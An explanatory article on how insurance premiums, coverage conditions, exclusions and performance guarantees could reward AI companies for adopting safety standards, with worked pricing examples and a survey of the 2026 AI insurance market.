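# Insurance premiums and coverage terms as rewards for adopting AI safety standards

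## How can insurance reward safety?

An insurer agrees to bear the cost of certain losses in return for a regular payment, called the premium. Insurers usually charge careful customers less, ask for precautions before they sign a contract, and turn some applicants away. A number of legal scholars, insurers and AI researchers now want insurers to do the same in artificial intelligence (AI). A company that met an AI safety standard, a written set of tests and precautions that make harm from an AI system less likely, would pay a lower premium, get more coverage, or qualify for insurance it would otherwise be refused. Much of the interest centres on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

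Insurers have long rewarded safety, mostly in mundane ways. In *Outsourcing Regulation* and a shorter version for the Cato Institute, Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) describe home insurers that give discounts for sprinklers and smoke detectors, and car insurers that often take off 20 percent for LoJack, a transmitter that makes a stolen car easier to recover. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) gives an example from Philadelphia in the 1700s, where fire insurers encouraged people to build in brick. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an AI insurance start-up, so he has a stake in the argument.

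### One policy, from application to claim

Suppose a company sells online shops an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, to answer customers and issue refunds. The company worries that a malfunction will cost a shop millions and the shop will sue, so it applies for liability insurance, which covers what a policyholder must pay to others it has harmed.

A company applies to an underwriter, the person or firm that decides whether to insure it, at what price and on what terms. The underwriter sends the company a long form about its testing, staff and past accidents. The underwriter may verify some of the answers, as environmental insurers do with site surveys, but will take most of them on trust.

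Suppose a company buys a policy with a limit of $10 million, the most the insurer will pay, and a deductible of $500,000, the part of a loss that the company bears itself. The policy also has exclusions, which are clauses that remove certain kinds of loss from the cover. Most general liability policies exclude harm that the policyholder expected or intended, according to *Regulation by Liability Insurance* (Baker and Swedloff, 2013).

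The insurer may then pass part of the risk to a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers, so that one terrible year does not ruin it. This gives reinsurers some influence over what insurers accept. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, want reinsurers to press insurers to recognise certain AI standards, and possibly to treat them as a minimum requirement for cover. (AIUC led that work, and several of the co-authors work for insurers and brokers.)

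In the spring the agent pays out $5.5 million in refunds that nobody was owed, and the shop sues the company. The insurer has a say in the defence and considerable control over any settlement. If the company owes the full amount, it pays $500,000 and the insurer pays $5 million.

Whether a company owes anything for harm it causes depends on the law. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays even if it was careful. If the law doesn't hold the company responsible for any harm, liability insurance has nothing to cover and the company has little reason to buy it. Comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) argue that without liability, insurance probably won't make AI companies bear the costs they cause. The comments appear on the Institute for Law & AI's website but give only their writers'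 views.

### What goes into the price

An insurer that means to stay in business has to charge roughly this:

premium = expected insured loss + expenses + cost of capital + profit

The expected insured loss is the chance of a loss multiplied by what the insurer would pay. Expenses cover underwriters, brokers and claims handlers. The cost of capital is the return investors want on the money an insurer holds in reserve for bad years. It rises when losses are volatile because the insurer then needs a bigger reserve.

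Suppose the refund company adds a safety measure, such as a human check on large refunds, that halves the yearly chance of the $5.5 million loss. These figures are made up and cover only one kind of loss.

| | Without the measure | With the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the loss in a year | 4% | 2% |
| Insurer's payment if it happens | $5,000,000 | $5,000,000 |
| Expected insured loss | $200,000 | $100,000 |
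| Expenses, cost of capital and profit | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Premium | $300,000 | $200,000 |

Halving the risk cuts the premium by only a third, because a safer customer costs about as much to administer as a dangerous one. The premium rate (the premium as a percentage of the coverage limit) drops from 3 percent to 2 percent. In practice, the cost of capital might shrink somewhat too.

Even the cheaper policy costs twice what the insurer expects to pay out. People accept that sort of margin because they dislike risk. Large firms mostly don't need to accept such a margin. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) attributes their purchases partly to the services that come with a policy, such as accident prevention and claims handling.

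### The insurer's levers

Pricing is the gentlest way for an insurer to encourage safety, since a company can turn down the discount if the precaution would cost more. Ben-Shahar and Logue count this as an advantage over a legal mandate, because companies that can take the precaution cheaply will take it and the rest won't waste money on it. They liken the premium to a tax equal to the harm a company can expect to cause.

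Conditions of cover leave customers less choice, because the insurer will not issue or renew a policy without a specified precaution. Cyber insurers, for instance, have settled on multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity on top of a password) as one such condition.

An insurer can also vary how much cover it sells. Baker and Swedloff point out that policyholders bear some of the loss themselves, below the deductible and above the limit. An underwriter who trusts a company's precautions could offer it a $50 million limit and a less careful rival only $10 million. Exclusions allow finer distinctions. Insurers of large businesses sometimes write "laser exclusions", which remove cover for one particular kind of claim, and an underwriter could agree to delete such a clause once the company passes a relevant test.

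Insurers keep monitoring their clients after the policy is signed. Pollution insurers, for example, send engineers to inspect how a landfill stores its waste, and tell the owner what to change. The engineers' findings can also affect next year's premium.

Insurers can also refuse to insure an applicant, which has more force the more the applicant needs the policy. Logue (2015) observes in *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate* that most people cannot buy a home without a mortgage or get a mortgage without home insurance, and that it is hard to practise law or medicine without professional cover. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) makes a similar point about AI, arguing that many American businesses effectively cannot carry on an activity they cannot insure. That is probably right for a hospital or a mid-sized retailer, but much less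 clear for a company with tens of billions in the bank.

The last method is refusing to pay. If the refund company said on its form that it tested every update but tested none, the insurer may be able to cancel the policy and reject the claim. Ben-Shahar and Logue defend this as a cheap way to keep applicants honest, because the insurer has to investigate only the few who file claims, while everyone who fills in the form has to worry about being caught. They concede that an insurer could abuse this power by asking deliberately vague questions, and they rely on courts to punish that.

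### When the underwriter cannot price the risk

To offer a fair discount, an underwriter needs to know how much a safety measure lowers a company's risk. In the refund example, she would have to know that the human check cuts the risk from 4 percent to 2 percent, and nobody has that figure for a new kind of AI agent.

A condition is easier for her to set. She needs good reason to think that the check prevents more loss across her customers than it costs them, and a way to confirm that it is in place. Baker and Swedloff describe insurers doing roughly this when they sometimes encourage a precaution without offering a discount, because they lack the information to calculate its value or because policing it would cost too much. Refusing cover is cruder still, since she needs only a threshold that applicants meet or miss. It is also a bigger threat, because a company without cover faces the whole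 $5.5 million alone, while the discount in the example is worth $100,000 a year.

In a 2026 essay, Trout argues that insurers should require companies to meet a sound safety standard before issuing them any policy. This would raise the minimum level of safety even where insurers can't rank the companies that meet the standard. He adds that even a crude premium, based only on a company's size, its sector and how widely it deploys its systems, does some good. Companies pay more as they deploy more widely, which discourages recklessly fast growth. But such a premium doesn't reward a company for spending money on safeguards.

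Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, think insurers face problems beyond setting prices. An insurer must know which safeguards work before it can make them a condition of coverage, and Schwarcz and Wolff find little agreement on this for AI beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing. Customers and brokers also push for light assessments, and an insurer that asks for too much may lose business to a competitor that asks for less. Both objections seem correct, though limited. A condition reduces how much an underwriter has to know, but a badly chosen one produces paperwork rather than safety, and even a good one gives a company no reason to do better than the minimum.

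### Does insurance make companies more careful, or less?

Economists have long suspected that insurance makes people less careful because someone else bears the loss, a tendency called moral hazard. In *Moral Hazard in Liability Insurance*, Parsons argues that liability insurance creates additional forms of moral hazard that are generally absent when people insure their own property. We might also expect more moral hazard in liability insurance, because a homeowner with fire insurance still doesn't want a fire, while a company whose product harms strangers may face only a financial loss, which the insurer covers.

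Without insurance, the human check saves the refund company an average of $110,000 a year (2 percent of $5.5 million). If the company buys a policy with a premium that doesn't depend on the check, the saving shrinks to $10,000, because the company would pay only the deductible after a loss. A $50,000-a-year check is then no longer worth its cost. If the insurer instead lowers the premium to reflect the check accurately, the company saves $100,000 on its premium and $10,000 on expected deductibles, which restores the full $110,000 incentive.

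The "regulation thesis", as Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz called it in a 2022 critique, holds that insurers' pricing, conditions and monitoring can reduce harm despite moral hazard, the tendency of insured parties to take less care. The main dispute is whether these measures can make policyholders more careful than they would be without insurance. Abraham and Schwarcz argue that insurers mostly undo some of the carelessness that insurance itself created. They see this as damage control and think calling it regulation gives the industry too much credit.

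Ben-Shahar and Logue think insurance can make customers safer on balance, because insurers often know things their customers don't. A factory owner knows which precautions she has taken but may not know how much each one reduces accidents, while an insurer with thousands of claims on file can tell her. The insurer also has a motive to find out, because it keeps the money it would have paid for each accident it prevents. Their best evidence comes from workers' compensation, the compulsory American insurance for injuries at work. They cite some direct evidence that tying premiums to a firm's injury record made workplaces safer, especially at larger firms. Trout, in the 2026 essay, adds that injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, after the law had made employers liable. The timing fits, but we can't tell from the drop alone how much was due to insurers and how much to better machinery.

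Directors' and officers' insurance, which pays when shareholders sue a company's managers, does little to reward precautions. The research that Baker and Swedloff review found small price differences, no discounts for particular precautions and no safety conditions. One industry veteran recalled sending a customer detailed recommendations for avoiding lawsuits. The customer sent them back, not wanting them in its files. Baker and Swedloff favour the explanation that top executives buy the policy with shareholders' money and would rather not have an insurer supervising them. *The Dark Side of Insurance* contains the harsher charge that insurers as a group profit when a danger persists, because people buy policies to cover it. A single insurer still gains from preventing its own claims, so this charge applies most strongly where insurers act together.

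Trout's 2025 article argues that insurance reduces harm overall when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard that the cover creates, which can happen only if something had already made companies less careful than they should be. (AIUC employs Trout but, he states, did not fund the research.) The standard example is a company that is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages a court could award. If the refund company had only $2 million in assets, that is the most it could lose without insurance, so the human check would save it $40,000 a year. With a correctly priced policy, the check would save it $110,000 a year, giving it more reason to be careful than it had before it was insured. But the company would never choose to buy the policy, because it would cost $300,000 a year and the company's own expected loss would be only $80,000. Trout therefore says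 that the law would have to compel such a company to insure.

He lists other reasons care falls short, such as a race for market share, overconfident founders and the hope of a government bailout. He expects insurers to help most with rare, very large accidents that hurt outsiders, because customers already punish companies for ordinary defects. Passing this part of the test shows only that improvement is possible. Whether insurers bring it about depends on who the policyholder is, what kind of risk it runs, and how the insurance market works.

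### A reward that insurers can withhold

Suppose some frontier developers adopt a costly safety standard and want others to join them. Publishing their safety research would benefit everyone, but it would give other developers little reason to join, because they could read the papers without adopting the standard. Trout similarly complains that each company pays the full cost of its own safety research while competitors get much of the benefit.

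Insurers contract with each policyholder separately, so they can sell a high coverage limit to a company that passes an audit and decline one that refuses the audit. The second company gains nothing from the first one's policy, so economists would call the insurance an excludable benefit. The text of the standard is not excludable. Outsiders are free to copy its precautions, which is good for safety, but they don't get the insurance by doing so.

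Refusing to insure a company that hasn't adopted a safety standard gives it a reason to do so only if it wants the policy and can't get a similar one elsewhere. A rival insurer with looser rules may cover it. A company rich enough to pay its own losses, or to insure itself through a captive (an insurance company owned by the business it insures), can ignore both the refusal and the standard.

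## What insurance can AI companies buy, and what do policies exclude?

Most companies that use AI already have some insurance for it, often without knowing. Their existing policies cover losses such as customer injuries or professional mistakes and don't mention AI. Insurers call this silent AI cover. The broker Aon estimates that it makes up more than 90 percent of the AI risk that insurers carry, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. The article doesn't explain how Aon got the figure. CSIS attributes a similar estimate, for AI agents only, to AIUC's study of the agent economy.

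Which policy might pay depends on the kind of harm. *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026), which the law firm Jones Day wrote for policyholders, places self-driving car accidents under general or product liability insurance, and discrimination by a hiring tool under employment practices insurance. The refund company from the earlier example would probably turn to technology errors and omissions insurance (E&O), which pays when a client loses money because a technology product or service failed.

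A policyholder can't be sure of silent cover until it makes a claim. CSIS gives the example of a cyber policy that covers the actions of a "user". If the policy defines a user as an employee or contractor, it may not cover an AI agent acting on its own. The think tank RAND warned in a 2026 report, quoted by the Journal, that AI losses fit badly into existing insurance categories, which leaves room for disputes. In a survey by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, one in five insurance professionals said a client had suffered an AI-related loss or claim in the past year. Insurance fully covered just over half of those losses.

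Silent cover also does very little for safety. According to CSIS, Lockton Re, another reinsurance broker, found that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks". So a company that spends months testing its agents pays the same premium as one that does no testing. Companies also have less reason to buy a special policy that comes with an audit as long as ordinary policies still cover AI.

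### What the exclusions remove

Insurers had the same problem with hacking. After the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, they realised that policies written for other purposes might have to pay for cyber losses, and the Lloyd's of London insurance market began requiring property contracts to include or exclude such losses explicitly. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) see AI cover splitting similarly, into policies that explicitly include AI losses and policies that explicitly exclude them.

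In the United States, much of the new wording comes from Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office (ISO) writes the standard forms that most commercial insurers use. In July 2025 it published optional exclusions for generative AI, effective January 2026. An insurer can add one to a company's general liability insurance, the basic policy for injury or damage to outsiders.

| Form | What it removes if the harm arises out of generative AI |
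|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under the part of the cover for products and completed work |

The forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. This definition includes any modern chatbot, but it's less clear whether it includes a model that only scores loan applicants.

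None of these forms would make much difference to the refund company. The shop lost money, but nobody was hurt or defamed and nothing was damaged, so general liability insurance was unlikely to pay anyway. The forms would matter if the agent gave a customer wrong instructions for wiring a heater and the house burned down.

The words "arising out of" make the exclusions broad. According to National Law Review, an insurer doesn't necessarily have to show that AI was the only cause of the harm. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Rosanes describes a builder who uses AI for one estimate and does the rest of the job without it. If someone later sues over the job, the insurer may be able to invoke the exclusion.

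The insurer W. R. Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for E&O, directors' and officers' insurance, and fiduciary insurance (for people who manage others' money). It bars claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an allegation alone might be enough to lose cover, CSIS points out. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the exclusion extends to a company's own policies and procedures on AI, and to its failure to spot AI-made content from others. This exclusion would hurt the refund company badly, because its E&O policy would no longer pay the shop.

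More may follow. A Verisk spokeswoman told the Journal that the company is considering further optional exclusions, including one for AI agents.

### How many policies exclude AI?

The most detailed count comes from Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace for contractors, and Rosanes reports its results. It found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to the end of July 2026, across 49 states and the District of Columbia. Of these, 2,369 were already in force. (The law firm Hunton, in *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, gives 2,369 as the number filed.)

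These are regulatory filings, so they don't show how many policies contain the exclusion. An insurer that files one form in 30 states presumably adds 30 records. Once a filing is in force, the insurer may attach the exclusion to its policies but doesn't have to. aicentral's *The coverage gap* reports that American International Group (AIG) told the Illinois regulator it had "no plans to implement" its exclusion. A spokesman later told the Journal that AIG adopts ISO's standard forms automatically.

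Still, CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and cites a report in The Information, a technology news site, that state regulators had approved over 80 percent of such requests. The number of customers who have lost cover is unknown. Joe Lam, the Verisk vice president who helped write the forms, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Hunton calls the rollout limited so far, but *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) describes exclusions spreading through both general liability and E&O policies.

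CSIS also reproduces a table that the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, adapted from work by Aon. The table sets 14 kinds of AI risk against eight kinds of corporate insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. Many of those combinations wouldn't be covered even without an AI exclusion, since employment insurance, for example, isn't meant to pay for patent infringement. The table is therefore a poor measure of how much cover insurers have recently withdrawn, though it is useful for seeing where a company might find cover.

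Marsh, the world's largest insurance broker, objects to the exclusions. In an October 2026 letter to leading insurers that the Journal saw, Nick Studer, who runs its insurance brokerage, called excluding AI a "backward step" that would increase uncertainty and disputes. Marsh will advise clients to look elsewhere if their insurer imposes an AI exclusion. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, made much the same complaint in public.

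Lam replies, in effect, that an underwriter who can't exclude a risk may refuse the customer. Each man is arguing his employer's case, since Marsh acts for insurance buyers and Verisk supplies forms to insurers. Marsh seems right about disputes, because the exclusions require only a loose connection between AI and the harm. Lam's point is stronger for a company whose main business is AI than for a builder that uses a chatbot.

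An exclusion doesn't reward safety by itself, because careful and careless companies both lose cover. It could help indirectly, by sending customers to a specialist insurer that inspects them before covering them. CSIS describes something like this in cyber insurance, where exclusions and specialist policies developed together over about 20 years.

### Cover for companies that use AI

Affirmative AI insurance explicitly covers AI losses and specifies when the insurer pays. Most sellers are small agencies that write policies on behalf of larger insurers. CSIS puts the highest limits at $25 million to $50 million per customer.

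In February 2026, the specialty insurer Chaucer and the AI insurance agency Armilla launched Vanguard AI, a pair of policies for organisations that use AI. According to their announcement (Chaucer and Armilla, 2026), Chaucer's policy covers hacking, outages and failed technology services, while Armilla's pays when an AI system gives wrong outputs, performs badly or takes a harmful action without any cyberattack. Chaucer's policy has a total limit of $10 million, and Armilla's has a limit of $25 million or more.

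The company would claim on Armilla's policy if the refund agent malfunctioned by itself, and on Chaucer's if an intruder stole customer data. If an intruder made the agent malfunction and also stole data, the contract would split the claim by type of harm. This removes one of the main disputes that arise under silent cover. The package also includes certification of the customer's AI model, though the announcement doesn't give the criteria for passing.

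Testudo, a British start-up backed by Lloyd's, began selling cover in January 2026 to mid-sized and large companies that use generative AI. A lawsuit triggers the cover, which is "claims-made", so the policy in force when someone makes the claim pays. A company that drops its policy could therefore have no cover if it is later sued over something its chatbot said while the policy was in force. CSIS and Leung et al. both list the product but give no separate limit for it.

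Small businesses can buy a policy from HSB, a division of the reinsurer Munich Re. According to aicentral, it covers injuries from AI-controlled machines, property damage from AI-written instructions, and advertising injury from AI-made content. The CG 40 47 exclusion removes coverage for roughly the same harms. However, Trades Coverage found no state-approved stand-alone product that would replace the lost coverage for contractors.

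CFC, a London insurance agency, added AI wording to existing policies across seven product lines in June 2026, according to CSIS. McGee (2026), in *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*, reports that CFC has also added explicit AI cover to its intellectual property policy. Beazley, a Lloyd's insurer, launched explicit AI cover before CFC did. Beazley's underwriters ask applicants a structured set of questions about how they govern AI, and CSIS describes the answers as a condition of cover.

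The insurer QBE sets the most explicit condition. It will cover fines under the European Union's AI Act only if the customer can show it complied with the Act's governance rules. This is close to what safety advocates want, because the customer has to meet an outside standard to get paid. However, a company that follows the rules should seldom be fined, so it should seldom need the cover.

Companies that use AI need this insurance partly because their suppliers accept little of the risk. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees paid over the previous 12 months, and CSIS says other developers offer comparable terms. If the refund company had paid $200,000 in fees in that period and the developer's model was at fault, the company could recover at most $200,000 of the $5.5 million under such terms. The big developers promise to defend customers against copyright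 and similar claims, but that wouldn't help here.

The new policies also have gaps. Hunton notes that some cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, and that others exclude "black-box" systems whose workings the customer can't explain. That exclusion could rule out most large language models. EconoFact adds that many of the new policies cover narrow risks, some of which the customer's older insurance may already have covered.

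In May 2026, Leung and colleagues tried to map the whole market by comparing 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, based on sellers' public claims. Of the positions sellers took on these threats, about 53 percent were claims of cover, 28 percent were silent and 20 percent were exclusions. These figures are compatible with Aon's 90 percent because Leung and colleagues counted each product equally, however few customers it had, and more than half of the products were AI policies or add-ons. They also warn that they would have counted far fewer claims of cover if they had checked the contracts instead of the marketing.

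A companion study compared the cover on sale with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents. Seven products were advertised as covering model drift, where a system performs worse as real-world data becomes less like its training data, but the study found no incidents of it. Only three were advertised as covering deepfake fraud, the most common recent threat. Drift rarely makes the news, so the study probably missed some cases. Still, the mismatch is consistent with insurers selling cover for risks they can measure.

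### Cover for companies that build AI

Insurers sell much less coverage to developers. AXA XL, a large commercial insurer, added generative AI to one of its cyber policies in October 2024. The addition covers data poisoning (tampering with what a model learns from), infringement of usage rights, and breaches of the EU AI Act. It applies only to companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, so a business that just uses ChatGPT can't claim. CSIS thinks these customers are easier to insure because the underwriter can check where the training data came from and how the company tested the model. A company that uses someone else's model can't supply that information.

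Smaller developers have other choices. Vouch, an insurance agency, works with a unit of the insurer Hiscox to sell AI cover to technology start-ups. Armilla offers a warranty that an AI company can show to nervous buyers, and Munich Re backs similar promises about a model's performance. AIUC sells liability cover of up to $50 million alongside an audit, and its customers include ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices.

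These products suit a company selling one system for one job. A frontier developer's model does thousands of jobs for millions of people, and a $50 million limit is small compared with the claims the developer might face. Anthropic, for example, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case. The largest developers do buy ordinary corporate insurance and some specialty cover, and OpenAI has reportedly obtained $300 million of cover through Aon. George Lewin-Smith, Testudo's chief executive, told the Journal that these developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if they could, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He sells AI insurance and benefits from talk of a shortage, but Aon's Kevin Kalinich has also said that insurers lack the capacity to cover frontier developers, and all the published limits are far below $1 billion.

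### One fault, thousands of claims

Insurers keep these limits low partly because they fear correlated losses, which affect many customers at once and have a single cause. According to aicentral, Kalinich told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but can't afford a mistake by an AI provider that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

Suppose an insurer covers 5,000 companies, each with a 2 percent chance per year of losing $5 million. The insurer should expect about 100 claims a year, costing $500 million. If the losses are independent, bad luck mostly evens out over so many customers, and the total will fall between $400 million and $600 million in about 19 years out of 20.

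Now suppose that all 5,000 companies use the same AI model, and that each year there is a 2 percent chance of a fault appearing in it. The average cost is still $500 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $25 billion in the year the fault appears. If that happens in year ten, the insurer has collected perhaps $5 billion towards its losses and is $20 billion short. To cover that gap, it would have to hold a large reserve from the start, which raises the cost of capital and therefore the premium.

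One very large claim is easier for an insurer to handle than thousands of claims at once, because a policy limit caps the loss on each policy but does little to cap the total. Reinsurance also helps less than usual when many policies pay out together, because reinsurers too rely on losses in different places happening at different times.

The example exaggerates, since no real fault would hurt every customer equally. Some companies would have a person check the model's output, some would use the model only to draft emails, and some would have a second model ready. CSIS cites the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, when one faulty software product disrupted many companies at once, to show how such a loss could spread. Nobody has yet seen an AI failure on that scale, and Leung and colleagues accept that their worry would look overblown if a major model failed and insurers coped easily. Until then, they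 expect insurers to cap what they will pay for any one provider's failure, or to exclude it. They found no product on public sale that covers losses accumulating across many customers.

Correlated losses also complicate the case for using insurance to make AI safer. The insurer in the example would benefit if the model's developer were careful, but its contracts are with the 5,000 companies that use the model. It can ask those companies to add human checks or keep a backup, but it can't make the developer run another safety test. If it had a way to tell which models were riskier, it could charge the companies using them more, which would give developers a commercial reason to improve.

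### Do safer companies get better terms?

There's no good public evidence yet that companies that adopt safety practices pay less for insurance. Neither Chaucer and Armilla's announcement nor Leung and colleagues' survey of the market mentions a discount for any safety practice. Sellers instead reward safety through access to cover, as with Beazley's questions, QBE's compliance rule and AIUC's audit.

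Insurers may well give discounts privately. The Journal reports that they often base AI policies on simulations of how frequently a system makes mistakes, so a bad result presumably raises the price at least sometimes. To confirm this, an outsider would need to compare the premiums of similar companies with and without a given safeguard, and the sellers don't publish that data. Leung and colleagues also found no published claims record for any of the AI insurance products. When they wrote, Armilla and AIUC had been selling their AI liability cover for less than two years, which is little time to learn what a precaution is worth.

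The threat of losing cover may affect frontier developers sooner than any discount. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, has suggested that insurance could help enforce the industry's voluntary agreement on internal controls. He argued that if staff reported a safety problem under the agreement, an insurer could in some circumstances use the report to deny directors' and officers' cover. Executives who feared personal losses might then fix the problem quickly, but they might also prefer that nobody write the report. One customer sent back his insurer's safety advice to keep it out of the files.

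## How does an insurer price a guarantee of an AI system's performance?

In one part of the market, the price of insurance depends on how well the AI works. Performance guarantee insurance pays when an AI system's measured performance falls short of a stated level, such as catching 99 percent of fraudulent card payments. The reinsurer Munich Re launched the first such policy, aiSure, at the end of 2018. Few customers bought it at first, according to *AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market* (Banham, 2022), but by 2021 Munich Re had enough business to set up a dedicated AI insurance team. Its coverage limits now go up to $50 million, a spokesman said in the Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times republished.

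Underwriters have almost no past claims to learn from when they insure a chatbot against lawsuits, but a fraud detector makes thousands of decisions a day that they can examine, and the bank soon finds out which were wrong.

### From a metric to a payout

The insurer and the customer first choose what to measure. The task has to be narrow, because a model that writes good summaries may be bad at arithmetic, and a single score for everything would mean little. Munich Re says in *Insuring Generative AI* that it would test a generative model on one specified task and have the developer restrict the topics and format of the inputs. The two sides also have to agree on what counts as an error, which is fairly easy for detecting card fraud and much harder for drafting legal advice.

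The next step is a test on representative data, meaning cases like those the system will handle in use. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, Munich Re reviews how the developer builds, updates and monitors the model, then estimates from the model's past performance how likely it is to fall short. Prosiegel (2023), who led Munich Re's AI underwriting in North America, lists other measures besides the average error rate in *Insuring AI*, a set of slides for an actuarial seminar. These include stress tests and checks on how performance varies over time and between subsets of the data.

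Munich Re researchers and their co-authors have also studied how to estimate the chance that a model is wrong in a particular case. *An In-Depth Examination of Risk Assessment in Multi-Class Classification Algorithms* (Ghandwani, Sarna and colleagues, 2024) compares ways to do this for models that sort cases into categories. One is calibration, which adjusts a model's stated confidence until the answers it gives with 90 percent confidence are right about 90 percent of the time. *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms* (2023) addresses the same problem for numerical predictions, such as house prices, without assuming that the data follow a particular pattern. All of these methods learn from past cases, so they help less when new cases are different.

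The parties then write a performance threshold into the policy. Dennis Bertram of the insurer Mosaic, which sells aiSure cover with Munich Re, gave examples in The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*. A property valuation model might have to come within 10 percent of the sale price, and a quality-control system might have to find 95 percent of defects. Mosaic's policies pay up to €15 million.

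While the system is in use, someone compares its predictions with what happened, and the insurer pays for the resulting losses if the system misses the threshold. The customer doesn't have to show that anyone was negligent. Munich Re says its cover needs "no legal liability element", unlike the liability policies most other AI insurers sell.

The premium depends on the quality and stability of the model. According to a summary on the web page for Munich Re's *Generating content with AI*, Michael von Gablenz, who heads the AI insurance team, describes the premium as "soft regulation" because it signals how good a model is. A developer that improves its model should therefore pay less, but outsiders can't check how much less because Munich Re doesn't publish its rates. The discount rewards accuracy at one task, which is a small part of what most people mean by AI safety.

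### Who buys these guarantees?

Most of the buyers are young companies that sell AI and need to win over doubtful customers. The buyers named in Munich Re's *aiSure* include FUGU, which screens online purchases for fraud, and SeismicAI, which makes an earthquake warning system. Another, Barker, values luxury goods that people use as security for loans. It promises to pay the difference if a valuation is wrong, and Munich Re insures that promise.

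Peter Bärnreuther, a senior underwriter at Munich Re, described two more cases on a podcast, *Insuring Non-Determinism* (Deighan and Diesinger, 2025). A start-up that estimates the health of electric-car batteries pays a customer eight times its fee for a battery if the estimate is off by more than 2 percent. Another start-up guarantees that its software will find every fault in a solar installation and raise no false alarms. Even a guarantee of perfection only determines when money is due, so the insurer can sell it at a price that allows for some misses. Bärnreuther says the price changes with the level of performance promised.

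It can be hard to tell which losses an AI model's mistakes caused. MKIII, for example, has insurance for a model that helps credit unions decide whom to lend to. According to Lucas in *AI makes mistakes?*, the policy covers "excess errors". It pays if borrowers default more often than predicted because of the model's mistakes, but not because of interest rates or the wider economy. Yet Munich Re lists "shifts in borrower behavior" among the causes it covers. Borrowers behave differently in a recession, so a claim after one could easily lead to a dispute over whether the policy covers the defaults.

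Guarantees can also lead companies to use AI more. Munich Re's *Case Study* of MKIII presents the cover as a way for lenders to approve more borrowers without holding extra capital. A credit union that lends this way might make better decisions but lose more in total if the model fails.

### An illustrative price

Suppose a company sells a model that makes 5,000 decisions a month for a client. The company promises to pay the client $1 million for any month in which more than 100 decisions (2 percent) are wrong, and it insures that promise. In this made-up example, one error doesn't make another more likely.

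If the true error rate is 1.5 percent, the model will average 75 errors a month. The count will vary by chance, with a standard deviation (the usual spread) of √(5,000 × 0.015 × 0.985), or about 8.6 errors. The limit of 100 is 2.9 standard deviations above the average. Under a normal (bell-curve) approximation, the model will exceed the limit in about 0.2 percent of months.

| True error rate | Errors in an average month | Chance of more than 100 errors | Expected payout per month |
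|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 75 | 0.2% | $2,000 |
| 1.7% | 85 | 5% | $50,000 |
| 1.9% | 95 | 30% | $300,000 |
| 2.1% | 105 | 70% | $700,000 |

An increase in the error rate from 1.5 to 1.9 percent makes the guarantee about 150 times as expensive, although a client would barely notice four extra errors in every thousand decisions.

The underwriter doesn't know the true error rate. If she tests the model on 5,000 past decisions and finds 75 errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 1.8 percent. Allowing for this uncertainty raises the chance of a payout in a given month from 0.2 percent to about 2 percent, and the expected payout from $2,000 to $20,000. With 100,000 test decisions, the chance falls back to about 0.2 percent. Bärnreuther finds card fraud easy to price and copyright infringement hard because there are far fewer examples of infringement to test on.

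More testing before the sale won't protect the underwriter if the error rate changes afterwards. Suppose one model starts the year at 1.5 percent and rises to 1.9 percent in July, while another stays at 1.7 percent throughout. Both average 1.7 percent over the year. An underwriter who set premiums by the starting error rate would give the first model the bigger discount, even though its expected payouts are about $1.8 million, against $600,000 for the second.

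### When the world changes

Prosiegel divides this kind of deterioration, called model drift, into two forms. In covariate shift, the system's inputs change, as when a fraud detector trained on American shoppers is used in Brazil. In concept drift, the correct output for the same input changes.

Munich Re has paid for the second kind. Bärnreuther told Deighan and Diesinger that the company insured a fraud detector that had learned to treat short-term hotel bookings as a sign of fraud. When COVID came, ordinary customers began making such bookings in large numbers. The model flagged honest people and missed thieves, its developers couldn't retrain it quickly enough, and Munich Re took several small losses.

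Munich Re now limits its policies to one year and asks how fast the customer's team could retrain a model and release the new version. In *Algorithmic Insurance*, Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki (2021) find mathematically that only retraining, not adjusting the model's settings, can bring a degraded model's worst-case losses back to their old level. They propose that the insurer renew the contract when the cost of renewal equals the extra risk that renewal avoids.

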